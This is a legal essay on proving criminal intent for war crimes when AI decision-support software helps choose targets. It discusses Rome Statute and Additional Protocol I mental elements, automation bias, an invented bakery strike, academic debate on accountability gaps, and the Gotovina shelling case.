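# Proving criminal intent when AI helped choose the target

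## What has to be proved, and where AI enters the decision to strike

Most war crimes have a mental element, or *mens rea*. To convict a soldier or commander over an unlawful attack, a prosecutor must prove both the act and what that person knew or meant at the time. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, rank and check targets, and lawyers disagree about whether this makes the mental element harder to prove. Press reports on Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza made the question more urgent, as did the 2026 war in Iran, where a strike hit a school in Minab on 28 February. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran were supported by Maven, a US military platform that analyses satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data to identify potential targets.

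In an invented example, an air force is fighting near a town. Its software compares drone video, phone signals and older imagery, flags a two-storey building as a probable rocket workshop and scores it 87 out of 100. An analyst spends four minutes on the file and confirms the target. A commander approves the strike, and an aircraft drops one bomb on the building, which is actually a bakery with flats above it. Eleven people from two families die.

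Those deaths do not by themselves prove a war crime. Nearly all the crimes on the conduct of hostilities punish the decision to attack rather than its result, as the law professor and former US Army lawyer Geoffrey Corn explains in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* (2024). Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), the crime of attacking civilians consists of directing an attack at them and intending them to be its object, whether or not anyone dies. A commander who aims at a crowded market and misses has committed this crime. The commander in the invented strike has not, if she honestly took the bakery for a workshop. Corn allows that results alone can almost prove the crime when an attack kills civilians in a place with no sign of military value and nothing points to a genuine mistake. In the invented strike,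 a defence lawyer would start with the score of 87, which does point to a genuine mistake.

### The duties in attack, and who answers for a breach

The commander had to follow international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought. Under the duty of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives, enemy fighters and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Before attacking, attackers must also take precautions, which means doing what is feasible to verify the target and choosing the weapon, time and angle of attack that spare civilians most. Software has none of these duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Submission to the United Nations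 Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but holds that the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must judge its lawfulness and remain accountable for that judgement.

IHL requires those people to make a reasonable decision on the information reasonably available at the time, so striking the wrong target is a violation only if the error came from unreasonable decision-making. Criminal liability at the ICC requires more. In Corn's reading, proof that an attack decision was reckless or even grossly negligent shows that it was unreasonable, but does not show the intent or knowledge required for the ICC's attack crimes. The Rome Statute also contains no separate crime of failing to take precautions. What the analyst did in those four minutes might therefore breach IHL without supporting a conviction at the ICC.

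This is one reason to distinguish a state's responsibility from an individual's guilt. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the targeting rules, a warring state is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. An inquiry can find that the air force did not take reasonable steps to verify its targets, even if it never learns which officer was at fault. The state must then stop the violation and make reparation. A criminal court, however, has to find that a particular person committed the act and had the required state of mind.

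In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako doubts that even the state can reliably be held responsible, because it is hard to attribute an autonomous system's actions to a state when they are unpredictable and no human specifically directed them. That seems too pessimistic where soldiers chose to switch the system on, since their choice is already an act of the state. The practical obstacles Mako raises are more serious, since states plead immunity and classify the system's design and training data.

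### How sure an investigator has to be

United Nations commissions of inquiry usually report a violation once they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that it happened. ICC judges apply the same words, from Article 58 of the Rome Statute, when they decide whether to issue an arrest warrant. To send the case to trial, they need "substantial grounds to believe" the charges, and to convict they need proof "beyond reasonable doubt".

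The standard of proof for an arrest warrant is far lower than the standard at trial, as the case of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, showed. In 2009 ICC judges left genocide out of his arrest warrant because an intent to destroy a group was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The Appeals Chamber reversed them in 2010 because they had in effect demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt for a warrant. That stricter test does apply at trial, where, as Corn puts it, criminal intent must be the only rational inference from the circumstances.

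Suppose the drone video in the invented strike showed washing on the roof, and the commander had watched it. Investigators might then have reasonable grounds to believe that she knew families lived there. At trial, her lawyer needs only one reasonable alternative, for instance that she trusted the AI's score of 87 over a blurred picture. This is where AI first affects the proof of intent. It gives the defence an innocent explanation, which may be true and which helps more when the standard of proof is higher.

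### What AI does along the targeting chain

Whether such an explanation is believable depends on where in the process the software acted. Armed forces divide that process differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, developing targets and choosing the means, executing the mission, and assessing the effects. The phases overlap, work can return to an earlier phase, and a decision to use force can originate in any of them before the weapon is on its way. An investigator looking for evidence needs finer stages: data, detection, target file, review, approval, release and damage assessment.

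Militaries turned to AI because of the volume of data. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), people were watching drone footage by eye when the Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, and by 2019 there were more than four million hours of footage from the Middle East. Software now sorts such video together with satellite images, phone signals and social media posts. One weakness arises at this stage, before anyone has looked at a target. The ICRC warns that training data can lose their value quickly once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

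Detection means picking an object or a person out of that mass. Some programs recognise shapes, such as a launcher or a truck, some flag changes at a site, and others analyse behaviour. One of the last kind, the US National Security Agency's Skynet, scored phone users in Pakistan on their travel and contacts to find suspected couriers for terrorist organisations. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that it was probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.

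*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars with the AI Now Institute, shows what can happen after a detection. It describes a fictional strike using technology that, according to the two groups, advanced militaries already have in use. A phone enters a monitored area and sends a text. Software intercepts the message and translates it from a dialect the analyst cannot read, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency protocol. The system matches the phone to a man named Christo and rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, the lowest score at which it classifies people as members. A human reads the target file only after software has translated the message, identified the man and classified him as a member.

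The analyst in the story has three minutes to review the evidence behind the score. He or she scrolls through machine-translated posts, has no time to check the translations, skips the rest and confirms. The danger is usually called automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary information or one's own checks. The ICRC considers it especially strong under stress and describes the end point as a "human rubber stamp", someone who attacks on the system's output alone. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and argues that the bias, together with opaque models and the replacement of qualitative judgement by statistics, erodes a decision-maker's capacity to apply the law at all. These arguments are about tendencies, so they make it plausible that the analyst deferred to the machine but cannot show that he or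 she did so in this case.

The commander who approves a strike sees a summary, which in the Airwars story the software wrote. In some states a computer also estimates the likely civilian casualties, and a program may suggest which weapon to use. Commanders have long acted on other people's work instead of examining the raw evidence themselves. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, so the fair comparison for AI is with that staff work.

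Weapon release is the last moment at which someone can stop the attack. Software may be describing the scene at this stage too. In the fictional strike, it classifies the figures loading trucks as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. Afterwards, image-comparison software can help to assess the damage. The results matter for later cases as well as this one, because a commander who has learned that three "workshops" struck last week were homes cannot claim the same ignorance about a fourth.

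At every step in the chain, an investigator should ask what kind of output a person relied on. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the systems into those that describe, predict or prescribe, and note that many do more than one of these. "Two trucks are parked here" states a fact that an analyst can check against a picture. A score of 87 is a probability, and anyone who accepts it also accepts some chance of being wrong, knowingly or not. "Strike before 14:10" is a recommendation, and an officer's approval alone does not show whether the officer weighed the harm to civilians at all.

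### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The software in the hypothetical strike is an AI decision-support system, which finds, ranks or assesses possible targets for people who then decide whether to strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, whereas the same error in a decision-support system harms people only if somebody acts on it. For a prosecutor, the decision that matters with an autonomous weapon is the decision to activate it, which someone makes before knowing exactly what it will hit. With a decision-support system, the prosecutor can look to a later decision to strike this particular building, and to the state of mind of the person who made it. The distinction is less clear in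 practice, because an officer who accepts every recommendation within seconds adds little to the machine's selection.

Diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has worked on them for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, the group's chair told delegates in September 2026 that the final wording depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The definition therefore excludes software that can only advise, but it seems to include a weapon that can attack alone, even when its crew confirms every target.

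The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the conference in November, states could not agree to open treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. In its draft report of July 2026, the group had asked that the functioning of autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Delegations changed the text before adopting it, and the chair described the final version as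 requiring that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons can be understood. Neither wording would cover the system that flagged the bakery, and that strike is governed by ordinary IHL and criminal law.

### Two kinds of gap, and three positions

Suppose the commander tells investigators that she saw the bakery's sign, thought families might live upstairs, and ordered the strike anyway. Investigators now know her state of mind, but if the crime charged covers only intent or certain knowledge, and not consciously taking a risk, she goes free because of a *legal gap*. Suppose instead that she stays silent, and the only record of her decision is an approval at 14:06. She may have been certain that families lived there, which the charge would cover, but nobody can prove it because of an *evidence gap*. A legislature can close a legal gap by widening the offence. Closing an evidence gap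 takes records, witnesses or admissions, and a wider offence helps only to the extent that it leaves less to prove.

An acquittal may also reflect neither gap. If she made a reasonable mistake, she is not guilty, whether the error came from an AI system or a human analyst. The academic debate on autonomous weapons has centered on this comparison. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) defines the "accountability gap" as the difficulty of holding individuals criminally responsible when they have little or no control over a weapon with some autonomy. It replies to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who objects that human targeting produces mistakes too. Any claim that AI makes intent harder to prove needs to be judged against how hard intent is to prove when humans choose targets without AI.

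The boldest claim is that AI opens a gap in the law itself. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) write in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that decision-support systems are creating a dangerous "accountability chasm", and they want courts to adapt existing doctrines to close it. Mako argues that lawmakers built IHL and international criminal law around human decisions, and that both falter when a machine makes the critical choice. Some of Mako's points concern the law, such as the point that command responsibility presupposes control over human subordinates. Mako's point that opaque algorithms make intent or negligence hard to prove concerns evidence, and the remedy Mako proposes is better logging. Only the legal points can support the claim that there is a gap in the law, and they are stronger for autonomous weapons than for a system whose output an analyst and a commander both accepted.

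A different position leaves the law as it is and holds that AI destroys the evidence of intent. Courts infer intent from statements, documents and patterns of conduct. *Human in the Loop or Human in the Dark* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes an "evidentiary collapse" in Gaza and asks what remains of intent when algorithms generate targets at scale and people rarely review them seriously. The essay is about genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group as such. A war crimes prosecutor has a narrower question about a particular attack, so the argument applies only in part, and best where the review was so cursory that the reviewer formed no view of the target.

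However, AI may leave more evidence than human staff work did. An officer who glances at a paper folder and nods leaves almost no record, while software can store the version of the file, the score, and the times of opening and approval. Even in the Airwars story, which its makers wrote as a warning about vanishing accountability, the system logs each piece of evidence behind Christo's score. That log would show what the machine used, but not which of those items the analyst had read before the three minutes ran out.

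## Choosing the charge: the state of mind each crime requires

The charge determines how much a log like that has to show, and which evidence is worth looking for. If a court can convict for carelessness, proof that the analyst skipped half of Christo's file may be enough. But if the prosecutor has to prove that the analyst knew Christo was a civilian, the same log could help the defence, because it shows that the analyst never learned the facts.

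### Intent and knowledge in the Rome Statute

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the general rule on the mental element, which applies unless a particular crime has its own. Under the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a person is guilty only if they committed the material elements of the crime "with intent and knowledge". Those elements can be conduct, a consequence or a circumstance. In the invented strike on the bakery, ordering the attack is conduct, the eleven deaths are a consequence, and the presence of a bakery and homes in the building is a circumstance. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

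States have sometimes set a lower threshold. Under the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps the judges interpret each offence, someone who forcibly transfers children of one group to another can be guilty of genocide if he "should have known" that they were under 18. The document has no such wording for attacks on civilians.

For some years it was unclear whether Article 30 covered *dolus eventualis*, the civil-law counterpart of recklessness, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) traces how the ICC's position changed. In 2007, pre-trial judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, held that awareness of a risk, together with acceptance of the outcome, was enough. In 2009, another pre-trial chamber rejected that view in the case of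 the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, requiring "virtual certainty" that the consequence would follow and ruling out awareness of a mere possibility or probability. The 2014 trial judgment against Germain Katanga, who had led a militia in eastern Congo, was equally strict, requiring that it be "nearly impossible" for the person to foresee that the consequence will not occur. A minority of scholars still think Article 30 covers some conscious risk-taking, but the strict reading now prevails at the court.

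That reading protects a commander who relied on the score of 87. If she treats the score as a probability, she accepts a 13 per cent chance that the building is not a workshop. That is far below virtual certainty, and so is the 50 per cent chance she would accept with a score of 50.

The strict test matters only for people who did not want the harm. Greipl imagines a soldier who activates a learning weapon to kill a wounded enemy but cannot predict in detail how it will behave. On most scholars' view, someone who means to cause a death does not have to be confident of succeeding, so the weapon's unpredictability is no defence. A few scholars read "intent and knowledge" as separate requirements that must both be met, so the soldier would also have to be aware that the death would follow. If a court agreed, a soldier who wanted to kill could plead that the weapon was unreliable. That result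 seems hard to defend, because a poor marksman who wanted to kill someone with a rifle could make the same plea.

### Aiming at a building and knowing what it is

The argument over virtual certainty is about consequences, but the crime of attacking civilians does not require any. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service for people who work on international crimes, quotes the Katanga trial judgment at length on what the crime does require. The accused must have intentionally directed an attack, intended civilians to be its object, been aware of their civilian character, and been aware of the facts that made the situation an armed conflict. The judges treated the choice of object as part of the conduct. The separate requirement of awareness that the people are civilians concerns a circumstance.

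This distinction is decisive for AI-supported targeting. The commander in the invented strike meant to hit that building, and the bomb hit it. If she was honest, she did not know the building was civilian. When decision-support software fails, the attack usually hits the intended location, but the description of the target in the file is wrong. It is easy to prove that she chose the building, but the charge also requires proof of her state of mind about its civilian status.

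The formulas from Bemba and Katanga concern results, so they do not directly answer how sure she must have been that civilians were there. Article 30 defines knowledge of a circumstance as awareness that it exists, and someone who thinks a building may be a bakery is not, in ordinary language, aware that it is one. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went slightly further in its Blaškić judgment of 2000, which the Case Matrix Network also quotes. The attack had to be intentional, and either the attacker had to know that the targets were civilian or it had to have been "impossible not to know". That wording covers an officer who denies having seen what anyone would have seen, but not one who had a real doubt.

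A commander who correctly identifies a military target may also commit a crime through the harm she causes to civilians nearby. Suppose she attacks a rocket workshop knowing that families live above it. The possible crime is launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the military advantage anticipated. For most crimes that involve a value judgement, the *Elements of Crimes* do not require the accused to have made that judgement personally, but a footnote to this crime requires it, based on the information available at the time. If a program estimated the casualties and the commander accepted the figure without weighing it against the military advantage, her lawyer can argue that she never made the required judgement. Her conclusion is easier to prove if she weighed the two carefully.

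The type of war also limits which crimes a prosecutor can charge. The International Criminal Court's consolidated Statute (2021) lists the crimes of attacking civilian objects and causing clearly excessive harm only for international armed conflicts, which are broadly wars between states. In a civil war, a prosecutor can charge an attack on civilians, or on a specially protected building such as a school or hospital, but has no separate charge for attacking an ordinary shop.

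### "Wilfully" in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I has its own list of serious crimes, called grave breaches, and states that joined the treaty must prosecute suspects or hand them over. Under Article 85, "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach if the attack causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. It describes recklessness as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will.

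The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this reading in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The trial chamber also repeated the rule that a person of uncertain status counts as a civilian, but it required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed that the target was a combatant.

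For a strike based on AI, that last requirement shifts part of the inquiry from the commander to the system. Whether a reasonable officer could have believed a score of 87 depends on how often the software had been right in similar places, what she had heard about its mistakes, and whether the video contradicted it. The Galić judges also wrote that the attacker must have been aware, "or should have been aware", of the victims' civilian status. That phrase is hard to reconcile with their exclusion of negligence, and it leaves some doubt about whether an officer who never checked could be convicted.

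The term "wilfully" matters in national courts but does not help a prosecutor at the ICC, which applies its own Statute. Britain, for instance, has made grave breaches of the Protocol crimes under its Geneva Conventions Act. The United States has ratified neither the Protocol nor the ICC Statute, and normally tries its soldiers under its Uniform Code of Military Justice.

### The charges compared

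An indiscriminate attack is one that is not directed at a specific military objective, or that cannot be directed at or limited to one. The Rome Statute has no separate crime by that name. Additional Protocol I does, but it requires that the attacker knew the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, which makes it nearly as hard to prove as the ICC's crime of clearly excessive harm. The ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, lists a broader crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that kills or injures civilians. The study gives intent or recklessness as the usual mental element of war crimes, but notes that it varies from crime to crime.

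| Charge | Source of law | What the prosecutor must prove about the accused's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians | Rome Statute | Meant to direct the attack at these people and knew that they were civilians |
| Attacking civilian objects, including schools | Rome Statute | Meant to attack the building and knew that it was not a military objective |
| Clearly excessive civilian harm | Rome Statute | Knew that the attack would cause such harm and that it would be clearly excessive |
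| Making civilians the object of attack | Additional Protocol I, Article 85 | Acted wilfully, which includes recklessness on the Galić reading |
| Indiscriminate attack (grave breach) | Additional Protocol I, Article 85 | Acted wilfully and knew that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm |
| Indiscriminate attack (customary crime) | Customary law | Intent or recklessness, on the ICRC's reading |
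| Genocide | Rome Statute | Intended to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such |
| Involuntary manslaughter | US military law | Culpable negligence: a blameworthy disregard for foreseeable danger to others |
| Negligent homicide | US military law | Failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken |
| Dereliction of duty | US military law | Knew or should have known of a duty, and neglected it on purpose, through negligence or through inexcusable inefficiency |

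The table omits wilful killing because the Statute limits that charge to victims protected by the Geneva Conventions. Protected civilians are normally those in enemy hands, such as detainees or the inhabitants of occupied territory. It is doubtful that the charge covers people in a town the enemy is bombing from the air.

Soldiers may lawfully kill in war, so a prosecutor who charges manslaughter or negligent homicide under national law has to show that the killing was unlawful before the degree of carelessness matters. A charge of dereliction of duty avoids that problem because the offence is neglecting the duty.

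### One strike, four commanders

Suppose any one of four commanders could have approved the strike on the bakery, each with the same file and score in front of her. Suppose also that each tells investigators the truth about what she was thinking, so that an acquittal can only result from the law, not from weak evidence.

| The commander who approved | Attacking civilians, at the ICC | Wilful attack on civilians, under Protocol I | US military law |
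|---|---|---|---|
| knew it was a bakery with families above | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty of murder |
| suspected it and went ahead | Probably not guilty | Guilty, if recklessness is enough | Guilty of involuntary manslaughter |
| never checked | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, unless she knew that she was taking a risk | Guilty of dereliction, and probably of negligent homicide |
| checked with care and was misled | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

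The software does not change the liability of a commander who knew that families would die, and she cannot use a score she did not believe as a defense. That knowledge alone does not make her guilty of genocide, however, because genocide requires a purpose of destroying the group to which the families belong.

For the commander who suspected, the outcome depends on the court. At the ICC, her lawyer will argue that she was aware only that civilians might be there, while the crime requires awareness that they were. The prosecutor can reply that she was wilfully blind, meaning she deliberately avoided finding out, if the evidence supports it. If that reply fails, the ICC would acquit her on facts that would lead a court following Galić to convict. The legal gap is in the Rome Statute, not in international law as a whole, and it would be the same if a human analyst had written "probably a workshop"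 on the file.

AI is most likely to produce the commander who never checked. A tired officer could always sign without reading, but a system that sends complete target files that look certain all day makes this easier. She did not accept a risk to the families in the flats, because she never thought about them. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so even an international crime widened to include recklessness would often not cover her. *I Plead Ignorance*, an article on autonomous weapons and "not knowing the knowable", uses a formal model to follow a user's state of mind after a strike has harmed civilians. If the user opens an inquiry, they learn about the weapon's faults and that knowledge exposes them to liability, so the law in effect rewards leaving the matter alone. The same incentive exists with decision support. If this commander had opened the video and noticed washing on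 the roof, she would have become the commander who suspected, and her legal position in every column of the table would have been the same or worse.

She may still know how reliable the system is overall. Suppose she approves thirty targets in a day without reading the files, each with a score of 87, and that the scores are accurate on average and the errors independent of one another. The chance that at least one target is misidentified is 1 − 0.87³⁰, or about 98 per cent. She can be nearly certain that she will hit something civilian that day, while believing of each building that it is probably military. She would probably not be guilty of the ICC's crime, since the Katanga judges required awareness that the people attacked were civilians, and she lacks that awareness about any particular building. A prosecutor relying on customary law has a better argument, which is that someone who approves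 thirty files unread is not directing her attacks at specific military objectives in any serious sense, and she knows the risk. The weakness in this argument is that each bomb did have a specific target, which a person or the software had selected.

The last commander watched the video, asked for a second source, learned that the bakery's sign had come down months earlier, and was still wrong about the target. She made an honest mistake of fact, so there is nothing to punish. Her case belongs in the comparison because much of the writing on AI and accountability treats every civilian death that doesn't lead to a soldier's conviction as a failure of the law.

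### Are risk-takers getting away with it?

Academics who disagree about this law largely disagree about which of the four commanders is typical. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, Marta Bo (2021) examined attacks with semi-autonomous weapons or AI support in choosing targets. She argued that a mental element such as recklessness or *dolus eventualis* would better capture the criminality of a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in such an attack. This person is the commander who suspected, who goes unpunished under the prevailing reading of the Rome Statute.

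Bo thought, however, that even the lower thresholds would not be met in most situations where humans and machines work together, because working with the machine changes people's perception of the risk. On that view, the typical commander never checked, or perhaps was misled. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, had reached a similar conclusion about fully autonomous weapons. Such a weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and nobody would then be criminally liable under existing international law.

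Kevin Jon Heller, who advises the ICC Prosecutor on war crimes, is not persuaded that this problem is special to AI. Heller (2023) argued mainly that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and never panics. On accountability, he pointed out, as quoted in Bo's reply, that people already escape punishment for accidents and mistakes. It is not a crime when a reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or when a soldier fires at a vehicle he honestly mistakes for an enemy tank. Heller therefore argued that the lack of accountability for autonomous weapons should trouble us only if it is greater than it is for human soldiers. He expected it to be smaller, because machines would misidentify fewer targets.

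Mistaken attacks can go without criminal charges even when no AI system chose the target. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban, and killed at least 42 people. The US military found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges.

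But Heller's examples are of innocent people. Heller says the soldier with the missile escapes liability as long as he "did not suspect that it might malfunction", which excludes the commander who suspected and went ahead. She escapes liability at the ICC because states chose a narrow mental element and judges then read it strictly, not because of the principle that honest mistakes are not crimes. Heller's comparison shows that AI did not create this gap, but it does not show that the gap is acceptable.

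Whether AI widens the gap also depends on how one measures it. Nobody has real figures, but suppose that in one war human targeting leads to 100 unlawful strikes, and prosecutors could convict someone for 30 of them. In another, AI-supported targeting leads to 60, and they could convict someone for two. By Heller's test, the result is better with AI, because 58 strikes go unpunished instead of 70. But the share of unlawful strikes for which someone could be convicted falls from 30 per cent to about three. A person who mainly wants fewer dead civilians would have good reason to choose the second war, though a family asking who was responsible for the bakery would be much less likely to get an answer in it.

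Bo's 2025 reply, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, concedes that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She argues partly that the word "mistake" hides a lot. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a targeteer can feel pushed into an unrealistic casualty estimate while the commander believes the approved numbers were acceptable and based on good information. When civilians die, everyone involved can honestly believe that the fault lay elsewhere. This can happen without AI, which supports Heller's argument. But it also suggests that some of what armed forces record as mistakes would look like negligence if anyone examined the whole process, and on that point Bo is more persuasive.

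Her other main point is that machine errors cannot be compared with human errors when each causes the other. Engineers choose the training data, the software shapes what the analyst notices, and the analyst's approval leads to the strike. This is convincing for decision-support systems. The software and the commander made the same error about the bakery, so it makes little sense to ask which of them performed better. In the rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepted that human-machine teams need study and that automation bias is real and powerful. Heller added that people also distrust machines that are right, and insisted that whether such systems improve human targeting is an empirical question. That is a fair answer about civilian harm, but the rejoinder does not return to criminal responsibility, so it does not answer Bo's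 claim that the accountability gap could be closed.

Bo expects the law to move from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, and from punishing people who carry out attacks to punishing those who fail to supervise. When she wrote, no court had tried a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. Her prediction is also hard to reconcile with her earlier article, because if working with AI stops people from perceiving the risk, a crime of recklessness will cover few of them, and only some form of negligence would cover the rest. Bo gives a reason to be careful with negligence, which is that in some aviation accidents the pilot was blamed even though control of the aircraft had shifted to automated systems. A broad negligence offence could similarly put the blame on the analyst who had four minutes per file because someone more senior had decided that was enough.

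Bo is therefore right about the commander who suspected. The legal gap there is real, but it predates AI and exists only in courts that apply the Rome Statute strictly. Heller is right about the commander who was misled. Neither has a good answer yet for the commander who never checked. Under present US law, the safest charge against her is dereliction of duty, which doesn't depend on whether anyone was in the building.

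## Inferring what a person knew from the evidence

Real suspects seldom tell investigators what they were thinking, as the four commanders in the bakery example did. Corn points out that an officer whose own words prove the crime has good reason to plead guilty, so most contested trials lack a reliable admission. Judges in those trials must infer the officer's state of mind from other facts, which the ICC's *Elements of Crimes* expressly permit.

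Lawyers call such facts circumstantial evidence. In an example Corn quotes from US military trials, testimony from someone who saw rain falling is direct evidence that it rained, and a wet street the next morning is circumstantial evidence. Neither kind ranks above the other in law. But a street-cleaning lorry could also explain the wet street, just as an AI system's recommendation can offer another explanation for a strike on a bakery.

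### The only reasonable inference

To convict, judges must find that guilt is the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. If another reasonable conclusion is consistent with innocence, they must acquit. *Proof by inference* quotes the standard wording of this rule from the 2001 appeal in the Čelebići case. It is a digest of rulings kept by the IRMCT, the body that took over from the UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

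In 2004 the appeals judges applied this test to Mitar Vasiljević, who had escorted seven Muslim men to the Drina river and was standing behind them just before gunmen opened fire. The trial judges had found that he knew the men were about to die, and inferred that he intended their deaths. IRMCT's *Standard of proof* recounts that the appeals judges overturned the finding about his knowledge, and that the remaining facts were not enough to prove intent. A case about the bakery could fail in the same way. If the prosecutor argues that the commander meant to kill families because she had seen their washing on the roof, the argument fails once there is doubt that she watched the video.

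Proof that someone knew of a risk may also not be enough to prove that they ordered the harm. Judges at the Rwanda tribunal had inferred that Tharcisse Renzaho ordered killings at roadblocks from his authority, his support for the roadblocks and his order to distribute weapons. The appeals judges reversed that finding in 2011. Even if those facts showed that he knew Tutsis might be killed there, they did not prove that he ordered the killings.

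The rule requires judges to acquit only when an innocent explanation is reasonable on the evidence, not whenever a lawyer can imagine one. In 2021, the appeals judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić held that a trial court need not discuss every hypothesis. If the commander blames the score of 87, the evidence should at least leave it possible that the system displayed that score and that she saw and believed it before approving the strike.

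### Gotovina and the 200-metre margin

Judges have already had to decide how much they can infer from a weapon's error rate. In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns in the Krajina, a region of Croatia then held by Serbs. In 2011, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him of taking part in a plan to drive out the Serb population, and found that unlawful shelling was the main means. They sentenced him to 24 years in prison, according to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač*.

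The judges inferred what the gunners had aimed at from where the shells landed. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a target the judges accepted as military, they treated it as aimed at that target. They treated a shell that landed farther than that from every such target as a sign of an indiscriminate attack.

None of the witnesses had proposed 200 metres. The tribunal's appeal judgment (ICTY, 2012) summarises the testimony of three of them. A Dutch artillery expert estimated errors of up to 55 metres from causes internal to the weapon, plus 18 to 60 metres for each outside factor, such as wind. But his figures were for a different gun firing from 14.5 kilometres, while the guns aimed at Knin were 25 to 27 kilometres away. The Croatian artillery chief estimated the error in range at 70 to 75 metres. A UN officer with long artillery experience thought a first shot within 400 metres of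 the target was acceptable.

The appeals judges found that the trial court had not linked its margin to any evidence or explained where it came from. It had also applied one figure to all four towns, although their distances from the guns differed by as much as eight kilometres. No judge dissented on that point, but they split three to two on its consequences. The majority held that without a reliable margin it could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. The prosecution said some had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target, but in Knin the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles.

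A simplified calculation shows why the margin mattered. Suppose misses follow a bell curve, and a shell lands 300 metres beyond the nearest military target. If the standard deviation is 75 metres, a miss of at least that size happens about once in 16,000 shots, so the gunners were almost certainly aiming at something else. If the standard deviation is 200 metres, such a miss happens about once in seven or eight shots, and the crater is very weak evidence of intent.

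The trial judges had used the margin to interpret other evidence, which also failed once the margin was rejected. Gotovina had ordered the towns put "under artillery fire", but his artillery chief testified that this meant targets already chosen inside them. Corn, who uses the case as an example in his article, was an expert witness for the defence and told the trial that the order was open to several interpretations. Artillery reports were incomplete or in code. Residents and UN staff had described shells falling all over Knin, but many of them had little training in judging artillery fire. At a planning meeting Gotovina had said of Knin that "we will destroy it in its entirety in a few hours". The majority thought this could describe what his forces were able to do rather than what they planned, and acquitted him.

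The ruling on the 200-metre margin is hard to fault, but the rest of the decision is more debatable. Circumstantial evidence is weighed together, and an order to shell a town, a boast about destroying it and shells spread across it support one another even without that margin. The majority wrote that it had considered the remaining evidence as a whole. The two dissenting judges would have kept the finding that the shelling was unlawful.

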